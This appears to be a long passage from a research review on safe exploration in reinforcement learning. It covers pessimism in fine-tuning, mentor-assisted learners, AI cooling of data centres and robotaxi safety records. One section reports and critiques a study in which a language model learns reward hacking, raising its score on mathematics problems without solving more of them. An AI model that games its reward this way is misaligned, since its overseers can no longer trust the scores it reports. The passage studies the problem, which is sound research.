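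None of the four algorithms has an explicit penalty like CQL's. Li and colleagues attribute the algorithms' low offline values to the data, which contain many failed attempts and few successes. Their results are therefore evidence that inherited values can slow learning, but they do not isolate pessimism as the cause. Like PORL, Li and colleagues' method discards the offline values, but it trains new ones on the old records before and during its trials, which PORL cannot do.

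### When pessimism helps

The strongest evidence for keeping some pessimism is in Nakamoto and colleagues' table. When the learner dropped the penalty at the start of fine-tuning, its average score fell from 42 to 29, but it rose to 71 when the learner kept the penalty. In two large mazes, dropping the penalty reduced the score to zero.

This seems to contradict the ANCHOR experiments, where removing the penalty did not harm final performance. Other safeguards may explain the difference. Cho and colleagues gave every learner ten value networks and used the lower of two randomly chosen estimates, which is itself mildly pessimistic. They also normalized the networks to limit wild estimates for unfamiliar actions. With these safeguards, WSRL, which drops the penalty, reached 68% and 95% in the same two mazes. But removing the penalty completely from ANCHOR caused a larger early drop in one kitchen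 task, so a small penalty still had some use.

The right amount of caution also depends on whether the new task resembles the old one, because a cautious policy stays close to the recorded data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four policies trained on the same data, ranging from the most optimistic, which maximizes predicted reward, to the most pessimistic, which minimizes uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy achieved the highest return when fine-tuning continued on the same task, but the most optimistic one did when the researchers changed the reward and the way the robot moved.

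A Bayesian learner can avoid choosing between optimism and pessimism. It keeps a probability distribution over each action's value and takes each action with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. In the hospital example, with 25 recorded days of setting B at 70%, the learner would estimate an 84% chance that B is better than A and use B on about 84% of days at first. If those 25 days had shown only 50%, it would still try B on about 16% of days, while the pessimist never would. Cho and colleagues list *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, by Hu and colleagues (2024), among the methods that relax excessive conservatism. A Bayesian learner would still need a separate limit on harm, because an action with a 16% chance of being the best may also have a considerable chance of being dangerous.

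### A test on a language model

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution during offline training can make a language model behave worse later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on recorded preferences between pairs of answers, using an AI model's ratings to determine the preferences. A coefficient, β, controlled how strongly the training held the model to its original behaviour. This form of caution restricts the policy directly and does not mark down values, so it is closer to ANCHOR's pull than to CQL's penalty.

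Sahoo and colleagues then trained each version further on mathematics problems, using the average score from three smaller models as the reward. The risk at this stage is *reward hacking*, where the model learns to raise its score without solving more problems. They measured it by adding up, over the course of training, how much the score's gain since the start exceeded the gain in the true share of correct answers.

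| β | Accumulated reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between β and reward hacking, but it is based on only three settings. Three unrelated numbers have a one in six chance of being in rising order. The measure also looks fragile. For the lowest β, the gap between score and accuracy once reached about minus three million, which suggests the calculation divided by a starting accuracy close to zero.

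Sahoo and colleagues' results do not support their suggestion that a high β makes the model's answers less varied, leaving it fewer ways to improve honestly. The measured variety was almost identical for all three versions, and the paper's own derivation implies that variety should rise with β. β also set the strength of the restraint during the second stage, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of cautious offline training from that of caution during learning by trial.

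## Environments in which one mistake is final

Many of the learners whose performance collapsed at the start of fine-tuning recovered, because the environment was reset for each episode. A surgical robot or a spacecraft may not get a second attempt, and most guarantees about learning speed then no longer hold.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example much like the Heaven or Hell puzzle, but with bounded rewards. One of two actions earns a reward of 1 and changes nothing, so the learner can repeat it forever. The other leads to a trap, where every action earns 0 and none leads out. In a second version of the world, the two actions' effects are swapped, and the learner's prior does not distinguish the versions.

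Suppose the learner picks the first action with probability p on its first trial. It survives with probability p in one version and 1 − p in the other, so no rule gives better than even odds in both. The first trial reveals which version is real, but a learner that tosses a coin does not survive that trial half the time. Its expected regret is about 5,000 over 10,000 trials and 500,000 over a million, so the average loss per trial does not fall with more trials. A prior that made the learner 90% sure which action was safe would raise its chance of survival to 90% if the belief was sound, but experience could not raise it further.

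Researchers usually rule this problem out by assuming that the learner can get from any state to any other, or that someone resets it after each episode. A less obvious way is to compare the learner with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, a learner in the trap performs perfectly, because every action there earns the same.

### A learner that has to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) showed that even this lenient standard is dangerous for learners that must meet it in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. A policy's value is its expected discounted reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. A learner is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the highest value attainable from its current position shrinks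 to zero with probability 1.

Their theorem assumes that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action has a value approaching 1. Under that assumption, with probability 1, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible as long as some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause it with at least some minimum probability.

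The event can be the learner's own destruction. If its destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the learner incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the learner carries out some plan 99 times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one until the learner carries out the plan for the hundredth time, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
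3. The learner never sees a difference between the two environments, so it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something lower. The gap does not shrink to zero, so the learner is not asymptotically optimal.

An asymptotically optimal learner must therefore carry out every such plan repeatedly. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the learner each time, the learner has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

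A weaker standard requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero. A learner that meets it is either destroyed or stops being able to reach destruction with any steady frequency. One such learner uses Thompson sampling, the rule the Bayesian learner used to choose between two hospital settings. For the asymptotically optimal learners already known, the conclusion holds even if the environment contains a heaven.

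The theorem does not establish when the destruction happens, so such a learner might work well for a very long time first. The theorem also depends on an extremely weak prior. The learner has to take seriously the possibility that its environment turns into paradise after the hundredth leap from a roof. If it could rule this out, it would have no reason to keep leaping. One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a sufficient height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

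### Learners with weaker aims

A learner that does not have to become optimal everywhere can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian learner that has a safe action worth 0.5 and an uncertain one. The learner gives a 50% chance that the uncertain action always pays 0. Otherwise the action starts paying 1 at some unknown time, with a 25% chance that it pays 1 from the start. Rewards at each step count 90% as much as those at the step before.

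Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, more than 0.5. If the action still gives no reward at step 100, the learner becomes about 99% sure that it never will. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, less than 0.5, so the learner stops. Nothing forces it to keep testing, so it may miss a reward that would have begun at step 200.

The theorem does not show that such a learner is safe, since the learner's first attempt could be fatal. It also does not establish what performance can be guaranteed for a learner that stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues found no known guarantee for general environments that lies between asymptotic optimality and matching a benchmark, such as the performance of a person who can already do the task.

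### Asking someone who knows

In the two-action world, the learner can remove the danger with one question to someone who knows which action is fatal. Kosoy points out that people already have the prior knowledge needed for any task a person can do, but that much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. If the learner lacks this prior, it can ask a *mentor* to choose an action, and so use the mentor's knowledge without a formal description. The learner then needs queries instead of trials. Unlike a baseline policy, the mentor does not have to provide a complete rule in advance.

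Cohen and colleagues designed a learner called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor act. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, the more often it defers to the mentor. In the long run, its expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's, and its chance of deferring falls to zero.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. Mentee explores as safely as its mentor acts, but it could still enter a trap when acting for itself if it generalizes badly.

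*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that remaining risk with a learner that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the top ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. The learner then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It tends to defer to its mentor when the mentor could plausibly do much better than that value, and it always defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

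The safety proof reverses the argument used in the proof about asymptotic optimality. For any event that has never happened, Cohen and Hutter consider a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No past observation is evidence against this model, so it stays among the learner's top models if β is high enough. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner either does something else or lets the mentor decide. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

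The chance that the learner is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of that model. If w is one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires β to be at least 99.999999%. If the mentor acts for long enough first, the evidence rules out many false models and w rises. At w = 5%, a β of 99.95% is enough, so the learner can be less pessimistic for the same degree of safety.

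A learner this pessimistic can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0.5, and the learner comes to choose the better action more than half the time. But nobody could run the full method on a complex task, because it would have to compare far too many models. The guarantee that the learner will reach mentor-level reward also sets no limit on how long this takes.

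*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the same idea to a learner that must stay close to an imitation of a trusted person. An ordinary Bayesian imitator avoids only what it knows the person would never do, while a pessimistic one avoids anything the person might never do. The pessimistic imitator sometimes has to ask for help instead of choosing an action, and the paper lists this continuing need for human oversight as a drawback that may be significant.

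### How many questions Kosoy's learner needs

Kosoy obtained an actual rate by assuming that the learner starts with a finite number of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor. The mentor must never enter a trap and must, in every state, have at least some minimum chance of taking the best action.

The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans as if it were true. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, and takes an action only if the mentor might also take it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the mentor. Since the mentor never enters traps, any action the learner takes itself is safe if the true hypothesis is among those remaining.

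If rewards matter over about H steps, the learner's regret is at most of order H^(3/4), and it delegates to the mentor on the order of H^(1/4) times. Ignoring constant factors, this means a regret of at most 1,000 and 10 delegations for 10,000 steps, and a regret of at most a million and 100 delegations for 100 million steps. The learner can approach the best policy even if the mentor rarely takes the best action.

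Large constants weaken this result. Both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so having 100 hypotheses multiplies each by 1,000. The regret bound then guarantees very little unless rewards matter over more than about a trillion steps. Such a learner therefore needs a strong prior from the start, meaning a short list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

### When risks multiply

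Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) dropped the list of possible worlds in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, their learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor for help. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

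The task is much stricter because the chances of surviving each round are multiplied together. A learner with a 0.1% risk per round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and almost no chance of surviving a million. The website's total regret could grow with √T, but here total regret has to shrink towards zero as the number of planned rounds grows. The learner also never observes the payoffs, because surviving a round does not reveal how likely a catastrophe was.

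One assumption, called *local generalization*, helps the learner. If the learner uses the mentor's action from one situation in another at distance d, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L × d. This resembles the smoothness bound in controller tuning.

Smoothness alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, worst-case regret approaches 1. In that case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

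In the proof, situations are drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1, which is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle of the section. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the learner identify the safe action in the next. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with L = 1. At least 90% of the sections never receive a query, so the learner has to guess in them and chooses the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action has a risk of at most 0.005%, and the average is 0.0025%, but over that many rounds the learner's chance of survival falls to about 0.001%.

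### When the mentor's behaviour is learnable

A learner can do better if the mentor's policy follows a pattern. For example, suppose a doctor operates on any growth above a certain size. If the doctor operates on a small growth, the learner can infer that the doctor would also operate on every larger one, so each answer covers many other cases. The *VC dimension* of a class of policies is the largest number of situations in which those policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. It is 1 for rules like the doctor's, but it grows with the number of sections in the construction with independent sections.

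Plaut and colleagues proved that both regret and the share of rounds with a query fall to zero if the VC dimension is finite and situations arrive at random from distributions that are not too concentrated. If an adversary may pick the situations, the theorem requires a stricter condition, which even simple thresholds fail. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor anyway, then lowers the weight of every policy that would have given a different answer.
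2. Otherwise it picks a policy at random, favouring those with the highest weights, and notes which action that policy proposes.
3. It finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took that action.
4. If this situation is too far away, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. If not, it takes the proposed action.

The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each one small. The learner doesn't need L as an input because it permits a smaller distance when more rounds are planned. In SafeOpt, overestimating L led to extra trials. This learner doesn't adjust to L, so in a less smooth world it runs a higher risk of catastrophe without asking more questions.

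### Mistakes that change what comes next

The learner in the 2024 paper only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a learner that must also earn reward, in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts in the same state but follows a separate path. If the mentor reaches a state where reward is permanently high and the learner gets stuck where it is permanently low, the learner's regret includes the difference in reward at every later step.

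They proved that any algorithm that guarantees a small enough total risk in the earlier problem also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Suppose the learner's mistakes change the probabilities of what happens next by a total of R. The probability that the learner's path departs from one the mentor might have taken is then at most roughly R, and each departure loses at most T. The regret is therefore at most (T + 1)R, and R shrinks as T grows.

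If n numbers describe a situation, both the regret and the number of queries are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. The 2024 algorithm needed on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) queries. The table shows what share of rounds can include queries under these bounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers describing a situation | 2024 bound, a million rounds | 2025 bound, a million rounds | 2025 bound, a trillion rounds |
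|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 53% | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 28% |

Halving the share of rounds in which the learner queries the mentor takes 16 times as many rounds when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10. This is because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations, and the number of answers needed grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues concede that for large n the number of queries is "only barely sublinear".

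Their learner needs two forms of prior knowledge, although they describe it as having none about its environment. It needs the class of policies that the mentor's policy belongs to and a way to measure how similar two situations are. It is also designed only to match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's learner can do better.

### Whether the mentor can help

None of these guarantees ensures that the learner is safer than its mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe in each round, a learner that matches it perfectly has a 63% chance of catastrophe over a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the system.

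A mentor who has never faced a similar situation is in the same position as the learner in the two-action world. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee does not cover this case because it allows new events that the mentor causes. They also warn against relying on a mentor to step in when the learner is about to do something dangerous. A person may avoid a complicated, fatal sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and may not recognize the sequence when a machine begins it.

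The theorems also assume that the mentor can answer before the learner has to act. The race car in Wendl and colleagues' experiments received 60 commands a second. Even if the learner asked about only 3% of them, the rate in the table, the mentor would get nearly two questions a second. A person could take over the driving for a while, but could not answer separate questions that fast.

The learner also has to notice that it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which a learner can pick up a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Asking for help consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the learner's internal state, it asked only after it had already made mistakes. Further tests suggested that its internal state did not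 represent the coin it was meant to reach. Late help is still useful in a game, but not after an irreversible mistake.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. Their learners mastered a set of training tasks alone, then faced changed tasks in which they could hand control to an expert for a penalty. The researchers compared 23 methods for deciding when to do so, in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained directly on the changed tasks with the expert present.

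Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a perfect measure of similarity. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray look almost identical, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a learner that compares only sizes will treat a dangerous case as familiar. The permitted distance can also be large. When ten numbers describe each situation and there are a million rounds, the 2025 algorithm accepts a stored situation up to about 0.28 away. If L is 1, one wrong action could then add 28 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

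Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of queries, because the learner would not have to ask about every situation. For cases without a mentor, they propose learning from bad experiences that are not fatal, as people do after food poisoning, but their model does not include this. Cohen and colleagues draw a comparison with parents, who arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring may lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck.

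## Cooling data centres with a learning controller

Mistakes are easier to correct when cooling a data centre than in a world with traps. The controller usually makes a new decision only every few minutes, so the staff have time to correct a bad one before it damages the servers. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) reports that cooling accounts for 7–30% of a data centre's energy use, so the potential savings are large. But according to the same paper, operators can't run the thousands of trial episodes that learners often use in simulators, each representing a full year.

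### Eight safeguards at Google

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out by hand, which took too much of their time. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe its successor, which controlled the cooling of several Google data centres directly. Every five minutes, the system did the following:

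1. It collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different actions.
3. It eliminated any action whose prediction was too uncertain.
4. It chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use that also satisfied a list of limits written by the operators.
5. The control system at the data centre checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

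The uncertainty estimate and the double check are two of the eight safeguards that Gamble and Gao list. The others prepare for failures. The system monitored itself continuously for broken limits, and if it found one, it switched automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. The cloud software and the data centre stayed in constant contact. Operators could overrule the AI at any time, which returned control to the rules that had run the cooling before.

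Those rules were the baseline policy, like the website's default page. SafeOpt enlarges its own certified set as results come in, but here engineers set the outer limits. The controller could not go beyond those limits until the engineers moved them, however much it learned.

### From 12% to about 30%

At launch, the controller used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the data centres had used before AI control. Nine months later, it used around 30% less. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

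Their graph is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because it plots average performance over the trailing twelve months. If that average includes months before autonomous control, it could rise even if the controller learned nothing. Suppose savings were 12% throughout the year before autonomous control began and a constant 30% afterwards. Nine months later, the twelve-month average would be 25.5% and still rising.

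The figures also come from a 2018 company blog post that doesn't give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier claim of a 40% reduction at Google drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

Gamble and Gao write that they confined the controller to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, and gave up some energy savings as a result. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They do not report how much they had narrowed it or how much more energy a wider range would have saved.

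### A trial on alternate days

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested a similar algorithm at two sites with Trane, which provides building-management systems. One site was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both used chillers, machines that cool water for circulation through a building.

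*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this trial as reinforcement learning but not Google's data-centre controller, because it requires a public primary source confirming that Google used more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe the core algorithms of the two systems as similar, which is some evidence that Google's controller also used reinforcement learning.

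The controller chose 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It had to keep the settings within 59 limits and their results, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant, within another 24. It could guarantee that the settings stayed within their limits, but could only predict whether the results would.

The controller used ten neural networks to make those predictions. It rejected any combination of settings if the networks' average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded a limit. For example, if the limit was 45°F and the average prediction was 44°F, the controller could use the combination with a standard deviation of 0.5°F but not 1.5°F.

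The controller always counted uncertainty against a combination of settings when checking whether it would stay within the limits. For 95% of decisions, it also counted uncertainty against the combination's predicted energy savings. For the other 5%, it counted that uncertainty in the combination's favour, so that it would try promising settings on which it had little data. Each trial lasted three months, and the controller alternated daily with the old rules, so it made at most about 650 exploratory decisions at each site.

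The learning controller saved 9% of the energy at the university and 13% at the complex. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand, and left out the two hours after each handover. This is a better comparison than Google's, which used past performance. The old rules were also a stronger baseline than usual, because engineers had tuned them before the trial.

The controller met the 24 limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. The building managers could tolerate small violations, so this trial does not show that a controller can learn without any. If the controller broke a limit by too much, or had no permitted settings left, the old rules took over automatically, and a person had to switch the controller back on.

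### Limits that were too strict

Building managers could easily tell whether a situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to write all their limits as formulas. Some of the limits conflicted, so at times no combination of settings satisfied them all.

In other cases, Luo and colleagues found that the old rules were using settings that the AI would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. Having stricter limits than the old rules probably reduced the AI's savings. The researchers worked with Trane to relax these limits.

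The savings grew during the trial, possibly for reasons other than the relaxed limits. Luo and colleagues suggest that the growth came from the controller learning from more data, engineers fixing software faults, and cooler weather leaving more room for improvement. They could not test these explanations separately in three months.

Other difficulties had little to do with caution. Temperature sensors drifted, and some recorded impossible values. Chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the controller would have had to predict demand much further ahead than for its other settings. The researchers instead wrote rules by hand for switching the chillers.

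### What the old records could teach

Luo and colleagues had almost a year of records from the old rules, about ten times as much data as their controller produced. But the rules had kept many settings almost constant, so the neural networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and demand, and not from the settings they were supposed to choose. Their predictions still matched the records well, so the researchers had to test separately whether the predictions changed sensibly when each setting changed. They eventually trained the controller only on its own data.

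In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues measured the value of exploration directly. They trained three models on different data to control the fans and water valves on a large server floor, and ran each for about a day. The table gives the relative cost of power and water while temperatures and air pressures were close to their targets.

| Training data | Cost |
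|---|---|
| Three hours of random changes within a safe range | 110.2 |
| One week of the old controller's records | 117.9 |
| Three hours of always choosing the apparently best settings | 140.4 |

Three hours of exploration gave a better controller than 56 times as much ordinary data. The third model also had three hours of data, but with no deliberate exploration outside the safe range, and it had the highest cost. Each model was tested for only one day, and the third had warmer water on average, but it also cost more when Lazic and colleagues compared periods with similar water temperatures and server loads.

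Although the old records were a weak guide to which settings were efficient, they showed the engineers which fan speeds and valve openings were safe. The controller could therefore explore within that range from the start. Without the records, Lazic and colleagues would have started with a narrower range and widened it gradually.

### Later deployments

Meta trained a controller in a simulator based on the physics of its buildings, because exploring on live equipment risked overheating and service failures. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a pilot that began in 2021 reduced the energy used by supply fans by 20% and water use by 4%, while temperatures stayed within limits. By 2024, the company was extending the method to its other existing data centres. A simulator can also provide a prior for a new building with no operating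 records.

Without an accurate simulator, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained their controller on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The records covered a narrow range of settings, so a purely pessimistic learner would have stayed close to the old controller. To let their learner move further from it, they built in knowledge of the room's layout and a symmetry that physical laws obey.

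The operator first let the AI control 4 of the 10 or 11 air-cooling units in each room, then 6, and finally all of them. The units' energy use relative to the servers' fell by 14–18% in the first stage, 16% in the second and 20–21% in the third. The stages took place in different months, so the weather may explain part of the difference, but separate tests also found larger savings when the AI controlled more units. The controller ran for over 2,000 hours in 2024 without breaking a temperature limit.

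The staged introduction gives a rough idea of how much caution reduced the savings. In the second room, the savings rose by about six percentage points between the first stage and the last. The air-cooling units there used about 37 kW, so the operator gave up savings of roughly 2 kW while it waited, compared with the 600 kW or so that the room's servers used.

| Source | How the controller learned | Reported saving | Compared with |
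|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | On live equipment, within a narrowed range | 12%, later about 30%, of energy per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control |
| Luo and colleagues | On live equipment, with 5% exploration | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | Old rules on alternate days |
| Meta | In a simulator | 20% of fan energy and 4% of water | Airflow settings of the original control system |
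| Zhan and colleagues | From records | 14–21% of air-cooling energy, relative to server energy | Old controller at similar server loads |

These savings can't be ranked, because each source measured a different part of the cooling system against a different baseline. They also aren't typical of the research. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 had tested their method only in simulation and 5 on physical hardware or in a working data centre. One simulation study published in 2026, *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control*, reports savings of up to 11% over a rule-based controller.

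Greater efficiency can also come with more violations of operating limits. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, a learned controller delivered 8.81 units of cooling per unit of energy, compared with 8.03 for the old rules. But it let the chillers run below their minimum load more often, for short periods when demand was low.

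NTT Data and Daikin planned to begin a joint trial in July 2026, aiming to develop a commercial product, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

### Why the companies could afford caution

A cautious controller cools the building while it learns. When it is unsure, control returns to the old rules, and the company loses only any extra savings the controller might have made. Suppose Google's savings rose steadily from 12% to 30% over nine months, and that a bolder controller would have saved 30% from the first day. The slower start would then have wasted about 7% of one year's cooling energy. If the controller were permanently kept to a narrow range, the loss would keep growing.

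Cooling is also slow enough for human supervision to be practical. A cooling controller makes one decision in the time that the race car in Wendl and colleagues' experiments received 18,000 commands. An operator therefore has a chance to notice a problem and take over, though some failures would still be too fast.

Caution slowed learning less because operating records showed which settings were safe. Before Google gave an AI direct control, it had also used a system whose recommendations people checked, so the approach was not entirely untested.

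The operator also bears most of the harm. If a server room overheats, the company that set the limits is left with slow or damaged equipment, and it keeps the savings if looser limits work. It therefore has good reason to weigh the risk against the savings carefully. This was less true of Luo and colleagues' trial, where a cooling failure would have affected residents and patients who did not set the limits.

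### The missing comparison

None of these companies ran an unconstrained controller alongside the cautious one. Luo and colleagues' trial measured how much a cautious learner saved compared with fixed rules, so it doesn't show how much caution slowed learning. A bolder controller at Google might have reached the 30% saving sooner, or it might have overheated a server room and lost the operators' trust. A safer experiment would be to alternate daily between tight and slightly looser limits, both within the range the operators already considered safe.

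Zhan and colleagues came closest to making the missing comparison, on a small test bed with 22 servers where overheating would not affect any customers. Two less cautious controllers used little energy but let the air at the servers get too warm. One of them was CQL, which lowers its value estimates for rarely recorded actions, regardless of whether they risk overheating. Zhan and colleagues' own controller stayed within the temperature limit and was the most efficient at every load they tested.

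They also retrained their controller with five and ten times the original penalty for overheating. At low load, cooling used 29.7% as much energy as the servers with the original penalty, 29.4% with the fivefold penalty and 31.0% with the tenfold one. At high load, the figures were 26.9%, 27.5% and 26.1%. Extra caution therefore had no consistent effect on energy use, though each test lasted only six hours. All three versions had also finished learning from records before testing, so the results don't show whether caution would slow a controller that was still learning.

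## Driverless taxis: slow and fast companies compared

Companies that develop driverless taxis have moved at very different speeds on public roads, which allows a comparison that was missing for data centres, where no operator ran a bold controller alongside its cautious one. The taxi companies began with a person in the car who could take over, much as a cooling system falls back on its old rules. They differ in how soon they removed that person and how fast they expanded afterwards.

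### Four companies

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By 2015 its cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, according to the RAND study *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). Trained drivers sat at the wheel during almost all such testing. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) dates the start of Waymo's public taxi service to 2020 in Phoenix, where its cars drove only 74,000 miles without a driver that year. Waymo announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023 (Waymo, 2023).

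Waymo then grew very fast. Its cars drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024, and its published total reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The service was open in 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). It still starts slowly in unfamiliar places. In Germany, it plans to map the streets first and test with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (AFP, 2026).

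Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expanded quickly in 2023. That August, California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any hour across San Francisco. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere that month and later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024.

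In the summer of 2017, Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND to help develop a framework for measuring safety. In March 2018 one of the unit's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator at the wheel had been looking at a phone. Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. In December 2020 it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. Uber has since offered rides in other companies' driverless cars, including Waymo's.

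Tesla instead sells driver assistance that ordinary customers must supervise, and aims to make it fully autonomous. Its taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. In July 2026 the company reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

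Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab had eight crashes in the two months after its launch that autumn, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a driver. Tesla's driver assistance has a much longer record, which includes deaths. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes recent federal filings, but a human driver was responsible for supervising the cars involved.

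It is unclear whether Tesla or Waymo is the faster company. Tesla put its software into customers' cars early, but by July 2026 its unsupervised taxis had driven less in total than Waymo's fleet drives in a day.

### How many miles without a death?

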